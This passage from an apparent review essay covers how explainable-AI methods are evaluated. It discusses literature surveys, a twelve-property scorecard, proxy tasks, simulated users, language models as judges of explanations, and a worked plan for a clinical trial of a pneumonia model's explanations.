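The same laboratory has since moved from searching for compounds to designing them. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used generative models, some of which build a molecule around a chosen fragment. Seven of the 24 compounds synthesised were selectively active against bacteria, and two of these worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against *S. aureus*. This is a good result for the designs, but it doesn't test explanations. Choosing the right fragment matters more in design than in search, because chemists have to synthesise each candidate instead of ordering it from a catalogue.

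The problem is harder because chemists need antibiotics unlike the existing ones, which bacteria already resist. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* notes that traditional computational methods often fail on such unfamiliar structures. The paper applies explainable AI to natural products, which are complex and poorly represented in the usual screening collections. Two fragments that always occur together in a screening collection may well occur separately in a plant or a fungus, and a model that learned to rely on the wrong one would then fail.

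Most of the work of making a drug remains even after chemists can correctly explain why a compound kills bacteria. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, say that around 90 per cent of candidate molecules fail before human trials or in the first phase, because they are toxic or don't work well enough. Wong and Collins say that researchers still need to predict activity under more realistic conditions, such as in the presence of blood serum proteins.

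## Tests that stand in for the intended users

Chemists can test an explanation by making the fragment it points to and adding it to bacteria. Testing whether an explanation helps people requires those people, who are often hard to recruit. Two of the fraud studies relied on the same three analysts, and the studies of clinicians reading medical images had a median of ten participants. Researchers may also have more explanations to compare than experts could review, because every change to a method's settings produces new ones. They therefore use substitutes that cost less: scores computed by a program, simplified tasks, opinion ratings, simulated users and, most recently, language models.

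### How rarely researchers test with people

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from the three main machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a user study. About another 4 per cent simulated one.

A language model classified the papers by answering yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. Errors at that rate matter most for features that few papers have, such as user studies. If the model wrongly reported a user study in one paper in twenty, nearly half of the 11 per cent would be false positives. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Still, an earlier review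 done by hand also found few user studies. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 22 per cent included a user study, and about 5 per cent included one with domain experts. A third offered only examples that looked convincing.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, mostly academics, who had used post hoc explanations. Eight had not checked whether the explanations were faithful, and five of those eight assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations. The most common check, used by 15 people, was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, but like the comparison with radiologists' outlines, this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Only four had run a user study. Even so,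 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five questions for new papers:

- Does the paper define precisely what the explanation is meant to achieve?
- Could an experiment refute its claims?
- Does it test faithfulness, instead of just showing a picture?
- Does it name a concrete use, instead of a vague benefit such as trust?
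- Does it test the explanation in that use, with people?

Where the last is impossible, they would accept an automatic score if an experiment has shown that it predicts how well people do the task. This condition is hard to meet, since the usual scores did not predict how clear fraud reviewers found an explanation.

They answer three objections to doing this groundwork before developing new methods. The first is that many existing methods are so flawed that building theory on them would be a waste. They reply that the groundwork they want consists of goals and tests that future methods could also use. The second is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. They reply that neglecting principles wastes more effort in the long run. Their most convincing reply is to the third objection, that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might too. They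 point out that deep learning researchers could see from rising accuracy that they were making progress, while researchers who develop explanations have no comparable measure.

### A scorecard of twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues sorted the existing measures under twelve properties of a good explanation. The table matches each property with people who particularly need it. These matches are based on what those people have to do, and do not come from the review.

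| Property | Question | Who particularly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? | Engineers and auditors, who act on the model itself |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Doctors approving a model for all future patients |
| Consistency | Do identical cases get identical explanations? | Welfare claimants comparing their letters |
| Continuity | Do similar cases get similar explanations? | Fraud analysts, who see many similar payments |
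| Contrastivity | Does it show why the result wasn't a different one? | Refused customers |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use ideas the reader understands? | Clinicians, who can check a named feature but not a bright patch |
| Compactness | Is it short? | Analysts with a minute per payment |
| Composition | Is the format easy to follow? | Lay people, who benefited from a path drawn on a maze but not from the same path in words |
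| Confidence | Does it include how certain the model or the explanation is? | Anyone deciding whether to follow advice |
| Context | Does it suit the reader's needs and knowledge? | Loan applicants, who need changes they can make |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already believes? | Experts vetting a model, who can treat a poor fit as a warning |
| Controllability | Can the reader correct it or interact with it? | Applicants who want to enter their own limits |

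A program can check several of these properties. It can test completeness by giving the model only the part of the input that the explanation highlights and checking whether the output stays the same. It can test contrastivity by checking whether the heatmaps for pneumonia and heart failure differ on the same X-ray.

Most papers that measured anything covered only one or two properties, and those that covered one often chose coherence. Coherence is a poor choice because it is another name for plausibility, which can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring as many of the twelve properties as possible. That gives a more complete assessment, but adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a high total can hide a failure on the property a group needs most. Researchers should decide which properties are essential to the group before they look at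 the scores.

### Simplified tasks and opinion ratings

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether evaluating explanations with an easier task gives the same result as evaluating them with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered each question and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates that the AI classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

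In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations. The explanations showed similar plates half of the time and ingredients the other half.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
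| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The simplified task gave the wrong result for preference and trust, and it missed the difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Even within the decision task, opinions were misleading, and a team that chose by preference would have picked the explanation that led to more over-reliance. People preferred the ingredient lists, but they accepted 52 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when they saw those lists, compared with 37 per cent when they saw similar plates.

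Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, since people judging a meal can ignore the explanation. A small follow-up supports this. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the simplified task. The researchers also repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. But the decision task was an online survey about photographs, so it may differ from real work just as the simplified task differed from the decision task.

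Explanations helped on average. People were right 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and 74 per cent when they also saw explanations, which is about what they would have scored by copying the AI.

Researchers still commonly test explanations by asking people to rate them. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations that refer to the same cues. When another 166 people rated these explanations against highlighted words, the written ones scored higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But people can be expected to like explanations built around what they already believe, and their ratings can't show whether the explanations would help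 anyone recognise more fake reviews.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals. Their choices were related to the features they had expected, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. So the survey partly measured coherence with people's expectations. If the network had recognised tigers by the jungle behind them, people would have rated a faithful explanation poorly. Stefanowski concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough, and recommends pilot studies and extra questions that check people's answers.

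### Simulated users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replace the human participant with an algorithm. They choose a question that users would have to answer, such as whether a model learned from faulty data, and generate many cases with known answers. For each case, they assemble what a participant would receive, for instance the features, the prediction and the explanation. They then train the algorithm on some of these cases, with the answers, and measure its accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for each kind of explanation and without any explanation.

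They compared the results with people's results on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, for which they took the human figures from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether increasing one feature would increase the output. The third was to detect the faulty ages that Kaur and colleagues had planted in their income data. For the second and third tasks, they recruited 20 people for each kind of information and gave them 15 practice cases with feedback.

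| Task | Information | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether an increase raises the output | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | Additive model | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the faulty ages | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64% |
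| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Prediction only | 67% | 41% |

When some explanations helped the algorithm much more than others, they also helped people much more. LIME was the best choice for the second task but helped little with the third, and the reverse was true of SHAP, so neither method is better in general.

If the algorithm succeeds, the explanation contains the information that the task requires, though people may still fail to extract it, as the gap between 100 and 67 per cent shows. If the algorithm fails after training on many examples, a person with 15 examples will probably fail too, and researchers can skip the user study. Chen and colleagues tried this with the dog-breed classifiers. The algorithm detected models trained on wrong labels more than 95 per cent of the time from the predicted breeds, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time from saliency maps. The human testers had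 also relied mostly on the predicted breeds. The algorithm's failure is weaker evidence when people have relevant knowledge that it lacks, such as a radiologist's knowledge that collarbones have nothing to do with pneumonia.

An algorithm's success also doesn't show that an explanation is true. If a method happened to print longer numbers for faulty models, the algorithm could get a perfect score from their length alone. Chen and colleagues therefore advise checking faithfulness separately. The algorithm can't reveal over-reliance either, because it learns from the right answers and has no tendency to defer to a model. Unlike people, it doesn't misread instructions. In a pilot study, several people took the definition of a positive importance score to mean that a longer piece of furniture would cost more, so the researchers had to shorten the definition.

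A newer kind of simulator learns to predict people's decisions, including their mistakes. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared one with real responses from an experiment of 11,774 trials, in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. When a person had written the text, participants' accuracy in the four conditions ranged from 61.0 to 66.6 per cent, but the simulator's predictions ranged from 53.4 to 72.9 per cent. The simulator correctly predicted which conditions were best and worst but exaggerated the difference between them more than threefold.

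### Language models as participants and judges

A language model needs no training on the task, so researchers can ask it to answer as a participant would. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, warn against relying on these answers. When they changed the wording of questions slightly but the meaning greatly, the models' answers diverged from people's, even for a model fine-tuned on psychological experiments. They recommend checking language models against people for every new application. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of an experiment's effects but did not reliably reproduce their size.

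To choose between two explanations, it may be enough to know which one people would rate higher. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* compared 14 models with people in five user studies of explanations and worked out when a model will rank explanations as people do. Suppose people rate explanation A at 5.0 and B at 4.6. If the model rates both a point too high, the order stays the same. The order changes only if the model overrates B by at least 0.4 more than it overrates A. The model's ranking is therefore most reliable when the gap between people's ratings is large, but a small user study would also detect a gap that large.

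Researchers also use language models to rate explanations directly. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-5.4 to rate explanations in four roles: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user without technical knowledge. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on simplicity, clarity, adequacy for the task, trust calibration (helping people trust the model to the right degree), actionability, transparency, faithfulness and overall interpretability. The study collected more than 17,000 sets of ratings, covering SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and two global methods. Ratings were generally lowest in the end-user role.

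To check the model's ratings, the researchers had 48 people rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The four text-only explanations gave 32 pairs of average human and model ratings, eight per explanation, and the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.69.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-5.4 can help choose an explanation. The model's average ratings in the study ranged from 2.9 for actionability to 5.7 for clarity. If people also find most explanations clear but hard to act on, the 32 pairs will correlate well even if the model can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Choosing an explanation depends on comparisons within each dimension, where the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. On actionability, the model put the explanations in nearly the opposite order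 from people. But each of these correlations comes from only four explanations, so they are all similarly uncertain.

The comparison also didn't test each role separately. It averaged the language model's ratings over all four roles and compared them with ratings from people recruited online, not from separate groups of developers, managers and end users. The low ratings in the end-user role may reflect what real end users think, or only what the language model associates with people with no technical background.

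GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings are its least convincing, because it received a description of the model and the explanation but could not run the model. It rated SHAP as the most faithful method and LIME as the least. Its input identified the method behind each explanation, so these ratings may reflect the methods' reputations. They barely correlated (−0.13) with the results of a test that removes the most important features and measures the change in output. Adding a chart raised the ratings on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness.

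Another judge might also give different results. Ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well on simplicity (0.80) but less on adequacy for the task (0.39). Ratings from GPT-5.4 and the smaller model Mistral Small 4 hardly agreed on simplicity (0.09). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may depend on the model and the prompt, and recommend using such judges to screen explanations before human studies.

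*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models and people agreed on the rank of only one kind of explanation, the baseline. People disagreed with each other much more than the language models did, so a panel of language models would give a false impression of consensus. Both people and language models rated longer explanations higher, with correlations of about 0.5. A language model that shares this preference will agree with people's ratings without showing which explanation helps them.

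### A worked test plan

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the likelihood of pneumonia from a patient's records and chest X-ray. Its developers want to add an explanation that shows three similar past patients and their confirmed diagnoses. The intended users are clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, and the explanation is meant to improve their decisions about whether to treat a patient for pneumonia.

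Before recruiting clinicians, the developers can train an algorithm to predict when the model is wrong, once from the estimate alone and once with the three past patients added. If the past patients don't improve the algorithm's predictions, they probably give no useful warning of the model's errors, and the developers should select them differently or drop the idea.

The trial randomly assigns 400 clinicians to two equal groups. The control group sees the model's estimate without an explanation, and the other group sees the same screen with the three past patients added.

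Each clinician makes a decision about each of 20 real patients from the hospital's records, whose diagnoses a panel of specialists has since settled. The model was right about 15 of them and wrong about five. The five should be mistakes the model actually made, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. They should include both missed cases and false alarms, and involve patients the model wasn't trained on. The clinicians don't know how many mistakes there are.

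The outcome is the share of correct decisions, calculated separately for the patients the model got right and those it got wrong. If the model is wrong about 10 per cent of patients in normal use, the trial contains too many mistakes, so the researchers have to weight the two results:

overall gain = 0.9 × gain when the model is right + 0.1 × gain when it is wrong

These invented results show why the weighting matters:

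| | Estimate only | With past patients | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 92% | 91% | −1 |
| Model wrong | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Average in the trial | 79% | 82% | +3 |
| Average in normal use | 86.8% | 87.4% | +0.6 |

The explanation prevents many errors when the model is wrong. But the model is rarely wrong, and the small loss on other patients cancels most of the benefit. The raw average would have overstated the gain fivefold.

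The researchers must decide what counts as failure before they see any results. Suppose the hospital decides that a gain of less than two points isn't worth the extra reading time. The explanation then fails if the whole 95 per cent interval for the overall gain is below two points. With 200 clinicians in each group, the interval here would run from about −0.7 to 1.9, so the explanation would fail. That calculation treats all decisions as independent, but decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. This widens the interval, so a real trial would need more people. If the interval included both zero and gains above two points, the trial would be inconclusive.

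The explanation should also fail the test if clinicians clearly accept more of the model's mistakes with it than without it, even if the overall gain is large, because the hospital relies on clinicians to catch those mistakes. The researchers may also record confidence and satisfaction, but high ratings can't change a failing result.
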